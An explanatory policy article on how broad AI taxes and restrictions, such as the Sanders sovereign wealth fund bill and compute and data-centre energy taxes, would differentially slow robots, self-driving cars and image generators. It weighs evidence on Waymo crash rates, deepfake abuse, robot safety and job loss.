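# Differential technological slowdown: how broad AI taxes and restrictions affect robots, self-driving cars and image generators

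## What is a differential slowdown of AI?

A differential slowdown occurs when a policy slows some technologies more than others, whether intentionally or not. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because lawmakers are proposing taxes and restrictions on "AI" in general. The term covers chatbots, warehouse robots, self-driving cars and image generators, which have different uses and dangers.

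On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, AI services or "advanced robotics", and would make it issue new stock until the Treasury owned half of it. That is much broader than the description in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), which called it a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the makers of three well-known chatbots. A company that builds warehouse robots and has never sold a chatbot would owe the tax once its yearly revenue from robots passed $200 million. Whenever it later sold a share to pay for a new factory, it would have to issue another to the Treasury, so raising money would cost its owners more than before. Tesla, the self-driving taxi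 company Waymo, the chip designer Nvidia and the computer maker Dell would all owe the tax, according to *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) in Reason, a libertarian magazine hostile to the bill.

The result is odder still because selling an AI model counts as an "AI service" only if training the model took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, while the Senate bill sets no such minimum for robots. The AI service clause could therefore exclude a modest image generator, while the robotics clause would still cover a robot with a smaller model inside it.

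### The systems in question

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. A computer repeatedly runs the model on examples, compares its output with the desired one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Developers measure this work, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The Senate bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is ten trillion trillion of these steps. Inference is the use of the finished model, which happens each time somebody asks it a question or a robot reaches for a box. A policy can tax or restrict training, inference or both.

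A large language model (LLM) learns mainly to predict text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Learning to predict text enables it to answer questions, write, program and operate other software. A chatbot is an LLM with a conversational interface. Most leading LLMs are general-purpose models, meaning they can do many different tasks and be used in many products. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models that qualify change from year to year.

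Some newer warehouse robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction (such as "put the red box on the pallet") into motions for the arm and gripper. A self-driving car uses readings from cameras and other sensors to control steering, acceleration and braking. A computer in the car does most of this processing, because relying on a distant data centre could delay braking. An image generator typically starts from random visual noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture fits the user's description.

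These categories overlap. Many vision-language-action models start from a language model that engineers then train further on robot data, and some chatbots can generate images. Lawmakers also have trouble defining the categories. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A tax can also affect products it doesn't mention. A House bill of August 2026 covers companies that develop foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models) or sell access to them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026). A robot maker that rents such a model could pay more if its supplier raises prices to cover the tax.

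### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints the passage. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial value, but he argued that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that make other technologies less hazardous. For example, vaccines and sensors should come early, and biological weapons as late as possible. His 2019 restatement of the principle replaced "implementation" with "development" and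 singled out technologies that raise or lower existential risk.

Both versions involve slowing some technologies and speeding up others. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reduces them to the idea of exploiting the ways technologies affect each other's risks "by affecting their relative timing". On this view, a policy that delayed a dangerous technology by two years and its safeguard by four would make matters worse.

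In a 2014 passage included in the forum summary *Differential technological development*, Bostrom argues that it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what context. This is his reply to the common objection that interference is pointless because any feasible technology will arrive eventually. Nielsen's harder objection is that people disagree about which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one may be more willing to strike first. In 2002, Bostrom put superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) among the technologies to speed up, because it might help with other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people today would class it that way. Sorting AI products into safe and dangerous ones is difficult for the same reason, and a classification that looks obvious now may not last.

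For years, people who worried about catastrophic AI tended to talk much more about making it safe than about slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that they had dismissed the second option too quickly. She wrote that societies routinely hold back valuable technologies, including nuclear power, human cloning and much medical research. Such restraint can also do harm. In one of her examples, U.S. regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

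She also questioned the assumption that countries and companies are in an arms race that none can safely leave. In one of her toy games, two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten from the other. If either builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each player loses ten. The payoffs are as follows:

| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
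|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0 | −10 |
| **You build** | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint can hold if both expect it. If the chance of disaster is low enough, the game becomes an ordinary arms race again, and if it is high enough, nobody should ever build. Grace made up the numbers, and we can't tell from the game which situation the world is in. But the game shows that "the others will build it anyway" rests on an assumption about the chance of disaster as well as about what the others will do.

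Her case for delay is that people could use the extra time. Safety research would continue, governments and public opinion might change, and even one year would give eight billion people more time to find something useful. She remained tentative about whether any particular slowdown was a good idea.

### Slowing on purpose, slowing everything, slowing the wrong thing

Grace counts several policies as slowing dangerous AI, such as reducing funding for the whole field, moving researchers from riskier projects to other work, or having developers halt a category of system until they have good evidence of its safety. The last two deliberately slow only chosen technologies, which follows the part of Bostrom's principle about slowing dangerous ones.

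A cut in general funding is closer to slowing all AI equally. If all AI slowed equally, AI systems would arrive in the same order, only later. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Differential technological development*, argues similarly that if the world of 1900 had arrived in 1800, the same later events would have followed a century sooner. Equal delay can still help, because other things, such as safety research and law, keep changing in the meantime. But equal slowing is rare in practice. A uniform tax slows products by different amounts, because some products use far more of what is taxed and some customers stop buying sooner when the price rises.

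A differential slowdown can also be accidental, when a policy slows systems that nobody was worried about. Sandberg observes, for example, that decades of drug prohibition left the production and use of recreational drugs widespread, while scientific research on them fell drastically. He concludes from such cases that bans affect researchers and businesses more than the technology itself, because these groups work in the open and want to stay within the law. The same is true of companies that sell robots.

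Grace expected that even poorly aimed efforts to slow things related to AI would slow AI on balance, since it takes little understanding to obstruct something. Barnett (2022), in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, replied that people who oppose AI for other reasons will produce rules that slow the dangerous parts only by coincidence, and that bad rules may be hard to replace later. Barnett also noted that AI progress depends on computing power, data and better algorithms, and that blocking one of these leaves the others running. The two views are compatible, because a poorly aimed law could slow AI overall while mostly slowing robots and image generators. For someone who fears catastrophe, the law's value depends on how much it slows the systems that could cause one.

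Some people who favour slowing AI already think that robots and image generators are the wrong things to slow. *How to think about slowing AI*, a forum post concerned with catastrophe, lists vision, robotics, image generation and medical imaging among the kinds of AI that "seem safe". It adds that perhaps all AI does except LLMs, some biological and chemical work and some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The post offers this as an impression, and only about catastrophe. Similarly, a low-risk application here means a use of AI that contributes little to a named harm, though it may do plenty of other harm.

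"Differential slowdown" is not a settled term. Bostrom and Sandberg write about differential technological or technology development, and Grace mentions "differential progress". Other writers discuss "differentially" slowing reckless laboratories, which distinguishes between companies rather than products.

### Four reasons to tax or restrict AI

People who want to tax or restrict AI usually have one or more of four motives: catastrophic risk, job loss, public revenue, and the harm data centres do to people living nearby. Whether it is a mistake to slow down the development of robots depends on the motive.

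People who fear catastrophe worry that AI systems could escape human control or help someone kill huge numbers of people. Delay helps them because, as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues, safety work at each stage of development takes time. A slowdown should therefore target whichever layer of the technology (chips, models or applications) creates the risk, as *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends.

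Economists' standard tool for harm of this kind is a corrective tax, set equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. Suppose, with invented figures, that an hour of computing for a frontier model does $3 of expected harm to other people and an hour for a warehouse robot does 10 cents. The right taxes are then $3 and 10 cents an hour. A flat tax of $2 an hour undercharges the frontier model by $1 and overcharges the robot by $1.90, so some robots that were worth building don't get built. That loss is collateral slowdown, the part of a slowdown that falls on products that contribute little to the harm the policy is meant to reduce.

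Slowing robots is a side effect of an AI tax meant to prevent catastrophe, but it is part of the purpose of one meant to protect jobs from automation, even though a robot maker would face the same delay under both. A machine that moves crates does the work of people who moved crates, so anyone trying to protect those jobs wants it to arrive more slowly. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes him as saying that AI "and robotics threatens the jobs" of Americans, along with their privacy and mental health. Bill Gates wants to tax both tokens and robots, Osmonbekov reports, because he thinks the present tax system encourages employers to replace people with machines. The economist Simon Johnson also wants to slow automation, and has called a compute tax, which is a tax on AI chips or the computation they perform,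 a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation". *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* quotes Johnson's description and disputes it.

A government that taxes AI mainly to raise money has no reason to want a slowdown, because a tax that discourages AI shrinks its own tax base. The tax base is whatever the tax is charged on, such as chips, electricity, tokens or revenue. The motive comes from a worry that AI will replace workers, who pay much of the tax that governments collect. Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* explains that the state may then lose sales and property taxes as well as taxes on wages. Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants AI to help pay for health care, education and unemployment insurance.

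Sceptics doubt that AI taxes are needed or would raise much money. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from a technology-policy think tank, says that the share of income going to machinery, AI and robots has not risen, and that the share labour lost went to housing and self-employment. That is a fair reply to the claim that income has already shifted from labour to AI, but it is only weak evidence about what more capable AI might do. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* doubts that any of the proposed AI taxes would raise enough to change the path of public debt. It also points out that a tax on true windfall profits would not discourage the use of AI, whereas the cost of a token tax can spread through every business that buys AI as an input.

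AI taxes are often meant both to raise revenue and to protect jobs. Rep. Greg Casar's office, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), promises that the House bill will discourage automation and pay for a public jobs programme. These aims conflict somewhat, because whenever the tax saves a job from automation, it also prevents a sale of AI that it could have taxed.

The remaining motive is to protect local residents from higher electricity bills. A large data centre needs a great deal of electricity and often new power lines, and residents may fear that they will have to pay for these. A charge on the centre's electricity is the natural remedy, though such a charge can also have other motives. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) includes an excise tax on data-centre energy among plans to spread the wealth of the AI boom. If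 the concern is higher bills, a product's contribution to the problem depends on where it does its computing. Generating a picture in the data centre adds to the centre's load, while a robot that runs its model on its own battery-powered computer adds almost nothing once training is over. If a broad AI tax slowed such a robot for the sake of local electricity prices, the slowdown would again be collateral.

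## How harmful and how useful are robots, self-driving cars and image generators?

Self-driving cars, image generators and robots can each do harm by contributing to a catastrophe, causing accidents, replacing workers, or helping a user hurt someone deliberately. The forum post that called robotics and image generation safe is probably right about the risk of catastrophe from most civilian products, leaving aside whether work on them speeds up more dangerous systems. The risks of accidents, job losses and abuse differ a great deal between products, and so does the quality of the evidence.

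### Self-driving cars

The best evidence concerns Waymo's driverless taxis. Other companies must report their crashes to the federal government but don't publish how many driverless miles they cover, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders can't work out how often their cars crash.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. Injury-causing collisions between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer for Waymo, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 87% to 99%. Injury crashes with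 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common.

Because Waymo's employees chose that method, an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, released one in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that federal rules at the time made companies report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side.

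Removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents left 736 crashes across all companies. Of these, 159 were judged worth reporting, or possibly so, and 64 of the 159 involved a Waymo car with no driver. Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million driverless miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. In the table below, a ratio of 1 means Waymo and human drivers crash equally often per mile.

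| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Someone injured, nobody killed | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Side-on or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Ran into the vehicle in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
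| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall result is solid, but some of the rows are based on very few crashes. There were only three cyclist crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from less than half the human rate to more than three times the human rate. The results also vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

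Waymo publishes more recent figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. It counts 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with an expected 65 for human drivers, so the Institute's cyclist figure looks more like chance than a weakness in the cars.

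The apparent size of the advantage depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its taxis drive most, and it adds an estimate for unreported injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco is still much lower than the human rate under either method, by 90% using Waymo's figure and by about 76% using Teoh and colleagues'.

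Newer equipment does not seem to explain most of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven car may be old, so comparing it with a new car full of sensors mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. But in an insurance study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. If newer equipment explained most of the difference, the second figure should have been much smaller.

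A stronger objection is that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as a sober, attentive person. Another is that nearly half the Waymo cars in the Institute's 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down, by 82%.

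The evidence is weakest on deaths. Human drivers in the Institute's data were in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about one every 50 million miles. Waymo had none over that distance, which is almost no evidence that its cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough for a statistical test of deaths alone. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* lists one death in the federal reports on Waymo from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled.

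None of this shows that self-driving cars in general are safe. Tesla had driven only about 380,000 miles without a supervisor when Electrek covered the Institute's study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company that files federal reports, but it compares only the mix of crash types, so it can't show how often any company's cars crash. Two earlier programmes ended after serious crashes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from General Motors' Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

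Waymo's cars also have faults that barely show up in a crash rate. In December 2025 the company recalled more than 3,000 cars for a software update because they might drive past a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing. On 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations, including one in which a pupil was crossing the road. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Federal investigators are also looking into a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

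Freeways have been another problem for Waymo. *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* (Dent, 2026) describes a June recall over cars that could enter construction zones at speed. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of such incidents, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. It then issued another recall before it had a remedy ready, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. But both the Institute's comparison and Waymo's own leave out freeways, so the low crash rates they found don't cover the roads where this fault occurs.

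Waymo's November recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A bad update, or a hacker with access to the software, could affect the whole fleet at once, whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people near one car. This is the most plausible way for self-driving taxis to cause a disaster, though at the present fleet size it would affect a few cities rather than humanity as a whole. Ordinary passengers have little opportunity to misuse the cars because they can't steer.

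Driverless taxis are meant to replace drivers, and Infobae reports that officials in some large American cities cite the loss of driving jobs as a reason for keeping Waymo out. A fleet of about 4,500 cars can't have displaced many drivers nationally, but a much larger one could.

### What a delay to self-driving cars would cost

If self-driving cars prevent injuries, delaying them leads to more injuries. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tried to estimate this harm in *The Enemy of Good*. They compared allowing self-driving cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they made the comparison under 500 scenarios, with different assumptions about when the cars arrive, how fast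 people adopt them and how fast the cars improve.

The core of such a calculation is simple:

lives saved in a year = deaths without the cars × share of miles they drive × reduction in deaths per mile

Suppose 40,000 people a year would die on American roads without self-driving cars, close to the 2016 projection in *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017). If the cars are 10% safer and drive 5% of all miles, they save 200 lives a year. Once they are 80% safer and drive half of all miles, they save 16,000. The early years therefore add little, and the total depends mostly on how soon the cars become both common and very safe. If a policy delays that whole path by one year, the eventual loss is about one year of lives saved at the final level, or 16,000 in this invented example.

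Kalra and Groves found that the permissive policy could save thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, as Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports. Waiting did not reduce long-run deaths in any of their scenarios, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

These results depend on cars improving faster once they are on the road. The Institute's data give some support for this. Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, although the 2023 figure is based on 16 crashes and the mix of cities changed. The school-bus recall shows that an update doesn't always fix the fault. The case for early release would also weaken if one terrible crash set back public acceptance for years. Teoh and colleagues say that the Uber and Cruise crashes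 damaged public confidence and shut down those programmes.

Later evidence has made the choice between 10% and 75% less pressing, at least for Waymo. Its injury-crash rate is between 68% and 89% below human drivers' rate, so by that measure it might pass even the 75% test. However, RAND's thresholds concern deaths, and nobody has the data on those yet. Adoption has been slower. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, while Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so its share was about one mile in 15,000.

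Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, so a tax on it would cause few deaths for now. If the tax prevented a tenth of those miles and people drove them instead, the crash rates Waymo reports imply about 62 more injury crashes a year, about four of them involving a serious injury or death. The harm would be far larger if the same tax delayed the spread of self-driving cars across the country.

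### Image generators

An image generator can't physically injure anyone directly, and it is hard to see how one could cause a catastrophe on its own, since it can't operate other software or invent a weapon. Fake pictures might worsen a political crisis, but this is speculative. The serious harm comes from what users do with image generators, and the worst of it is sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated images that show a real person naked or in a sexual act.

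In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026), a campaign group, estimated in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images. It counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and didn't establish how many images showed real people who hadn't consented, so three million isn't a count of victims. Even a small fraction of that number would be a great deal of abuse for one product in eleven days.

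The child-protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). One in eight knew someone who had been targeted with deepfake nudes, and one in seventeen had been targeted themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but is unlikely to explain most of it.

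Fraud is a smaller and less well-measured problem. AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims, said AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents it saw in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. AppZen profits from worry about fake receipts, and its customers may not be typical. Still, people can now make a convincing fake receipt by typing a sentence into an image generator, without the skill that forging one used to require.

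Artists lose work to image generators even when nobody misuses the technology. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that after image generators came out, advertisements for image-making work such as graphic design on a large freelancing platform fell by 17% relative to work that AI was less able to do. The study covers one platform up to mid-2023, so it doesn't measure the effect on salaried illustrators or the effect of newer models. Separately from any loss of work, many artists object that developers trained the models on their pictures without permission or payment.

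Image generators also benefit people who make pictures and people who need them. *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) followed more than 50,000 users of an online art site. Those who took up image generators produced about 25% more, and viewers became about 50% more likely to mark their work as a favourite, but the average picture became less novel. The study can't measure the benefit to teachers or small shops that would otherwise have had no illustrations, which may be larger.

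Most generated images hurt nobody, but a small number can do lasting damage to the people they depict. The number of images, or the computation used to make them, is therefore a poor measure of abuse. It is a somewhat better measure of illustrators' lost commissions, because ordinary, lawful images compete with their work.

### Robots

Robots range from fenced-off welding arms to armed drones, but most of the long-term evidence concerns industrial machines like the welding arms. These rarely kill people. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States*, found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. Most involved stationary robots, often during maintenance.

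Robots also take over dangerous work. *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared American workplaces with different exposure to industrial robots. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure (a typical difference between the workplaces) went with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers. But robots can make the remaining human work faster and more repetitive. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran) found that Amazon's robotic warehouses had about 40% fewer severe injuries than its other warehouses, but 77% more minor ones.

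The evidence on employment is more contentious. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, studied industries in 17 countries over nearly the same period. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour, and found no significant fall in total employment, although less-skilled workers' share of it fell. These findings could both be true, because a town can lose jobs when its factory automates while cheaper goods create work elsewhere.

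These studies describe robots that repeat movements a technician has programmed. A robot that runs a vision-language-action model can attempt tasks nobody programmed in detail, and it may work beside people rather than behind a fence. It could do more useful work than the older machines, displace more workers and make stranger mistakes. Evidence from caged welding arms is a weak guide to its accident rate, and it doesn't yet have a safety record comparable to Waymo's, which covers millions of miles.

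Military robots are the clearest exception to the idea that robotics is safe. They share some components with warehouse robots but are far more dangerous. Small attack drones often miss because jamming cuts the pilot's radio link near the target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025) reports that letting software steer the last stretch raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to around 70–80%, though these are wartime estimates and not results from controlled trials. This helps a country under attack defend itself, but an aggressor can use the same capability, and cheap weapons that need no pilot could one day let a small group kill on a scale that now takes an army.

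### Where "low-risk" holds

The table assigns each product a rating for each harm. The entries for catastrophe rest on argument rather than measurement.

| Harm | Self-driving cars | Image generators | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe** | Low-risk at present fleet sizes; a shared software fault could hit many cars at once | Low-risk on their own; political effects uncertain | Low-risk for most civilian robots; fails for autonomous weapons |
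| **Accidents** | Waymo is safer than human drivers on city streets; evidence missing on deaths, freeways and other companies | Low-risk | Few deaths from older industrial robots, with mixed effects on injuries; evidence missing for newer robots |
| **Job loss** | Fails: replacing drivers is the purpose, though few cars are in service | Fails for some freelance artists; evidence missing on salaried work | Fails for some workers and towns; effect on total employment disputed |
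| **Abuse by users** | Low-risk for passengers; evidence missing on hacking | Fails: sexual deepfakes are widespread, and fraud is growing | Fails for armed drones; evidence missing for household and warehouse robots |

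## How would a tax on AI reach these products, and which would it slow most?

A robot maker can owe an AI tax itself, or pay part of another company's tax through higher prices. The indirect route matters a great deal for robots, self-driving cars and image generators, because many proposed taxes fall on businesses earlier in the production chain. Data centres use chips and electricity to supply computing power, developers use this computing power to train and run models, and other companies build the models into products.

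*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible taxes at nearly every point on this chain, which would fall on data-centre operators, chip importers, AI companies, their business customers or employers who automate. Ramzanali works on AI policy at Vanderbilt University and has publicly supported one of the bills discussed below, so he isn't neutral about whether to tax AI. But his list shows how much the options vary, from separate taxes on robots and robotaxis to taxes on electricity and water that don't target particular AI products.

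The company that pays a tax to the government may pass much of it on to its customers. If a data centre owes $10 more in tax on an order and raises its price by $7, the customer bears 70% of the tax. Economists call this share the pass-through.

### Chips and computing power

Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants a tax on computing power, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. The economist Simon Johnson is interested in one because it could slow automation. A serious argument for this is that existing taxes can favour software over workers. Suppose a clerk costs an employer $30 an hour, including $4 of tax on her wages, and software can do the same work for $28. The employer will choose the software, although the clerk would cost only $26 without the tax. A $4 tax on the software would raise its cost to $32 and save her job. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026),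 in *Position*, defend robot taxes on the grounds that governments generally tax labour more heavily than capital.

There is also a case for going further than equal treatment. When a company lays off its clerks, other businesses lose the money those clerks would have spent with them, and the company has no reason to count that loss. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites work by Falk and Tsoukalas that justifies a corrective tax on automation on these grounds.

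Computing power is tempting to tax because large computing jobs leave records. Irwin and colleagues rate a tax on arithmetic operations as easy to audit but with a high risk of discouraging innovation. Both ratings are their judgements rather than measurements.

Computing power is a poor measure of lost jobs. Software that answers customers' complaints uses a data centre all day, so a compute tax would slow the replacement of call-centre workers. A robotaxi also replaces a worker, but it does most of its computing in the car, so a tax that covered only data centres would do little to protect taxi drivers. It would also raise costs for a laboratory that uses a data centre to look for new medicines, even if the laboratory had laid off nobody.

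Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects that the tax would make every productive use of computing more expensive. It quotes a Brookings Institution study that compares the idea to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". This is a good argument against a compute tax meant only to raise money, but a weaker one against someone like Johnson, who wants to slow automation and accepts some loss of output in return.

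Congress could also make computing power more expensive without passing a compute tax. American companies can currently deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year, a rule known as bonus depreciation. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, which would withdraw this benefit from AI data centres.

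In a simplified example, a company buys $100 million of chips and pays corporate tax at 21%. If it deducts the whole cost at once, it saves $21 million this year. If it must spread the deduction equally over five years, it saves the same total in yearly instalments of $4.2 million. Those are worth about $18.1 million today if the company could earn 8% a year on its money. The change therefore costs it about $2.9 million, which is like a tax of about 3% on the chips.

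This would affect profitable companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft immediately. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have no profits to deduct anything from yet. They would mostly pay through higher prices for the computing power they rent. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) cites an estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Akin, a law firm that advises companies on such matters, thinks Congress is more likely to withdraw tax breaks than to create a large new tax, partly because some Republicans also want to withdraw them.

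If a tax made data-centre chips more expensive, companies that run image generators would pay more both to train their models and to produce each image. Makers of warehouse robots and self-driving cars would pay more mainly for training. A tariff on all imported AI chips could affect them more, because it might also cover the chips inside the robots and cars.

### Data centres and their electricity

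Taxes on data centres are often meant instead to make the industry pay for its effects on local people. Faivre and Cen give the example of Ohio, where the utility AEP told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Virginia has already passed the first American excise tax on data centres' electricity, but kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment. The state therefore taxes the running of data centres while still subsidising their construction.

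Senator Elizabeth Warren wants something similar at the federal level. In a Time article quoted in Fox Business' *Elizabeth Warren calls for taxing AI industry to 'invest in people'*, she calls for "a reasonable excise tax on the energy used by data centers" as a first step towards taxing AI companies directly. Her reasons include electricity bills, and she also warns that people who lose their jobs to AI may lose their health insurance.

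In August, Representative Andrea Salinas introduced the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* in the U.S. Congress. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that the bill would charge data centres with more than one megawatt of power capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. The tax as described is not limited to AI, so data centres that store email or stream films would also pay it.

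A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour is unlikely to slow any of these products much. If an AI chip and its cooling together draw one kilowatt, and a developer rents the chip for $2 an hour, the tax adds one cent, or 0.5%, to the hourly price. If the chip takes ten seconds to produce a picture, the tax on that picture is about 0.003 cents. A robotaxi charges its battery at a depot, so the tax doesn't cover the electricity that powers its onboard computer.

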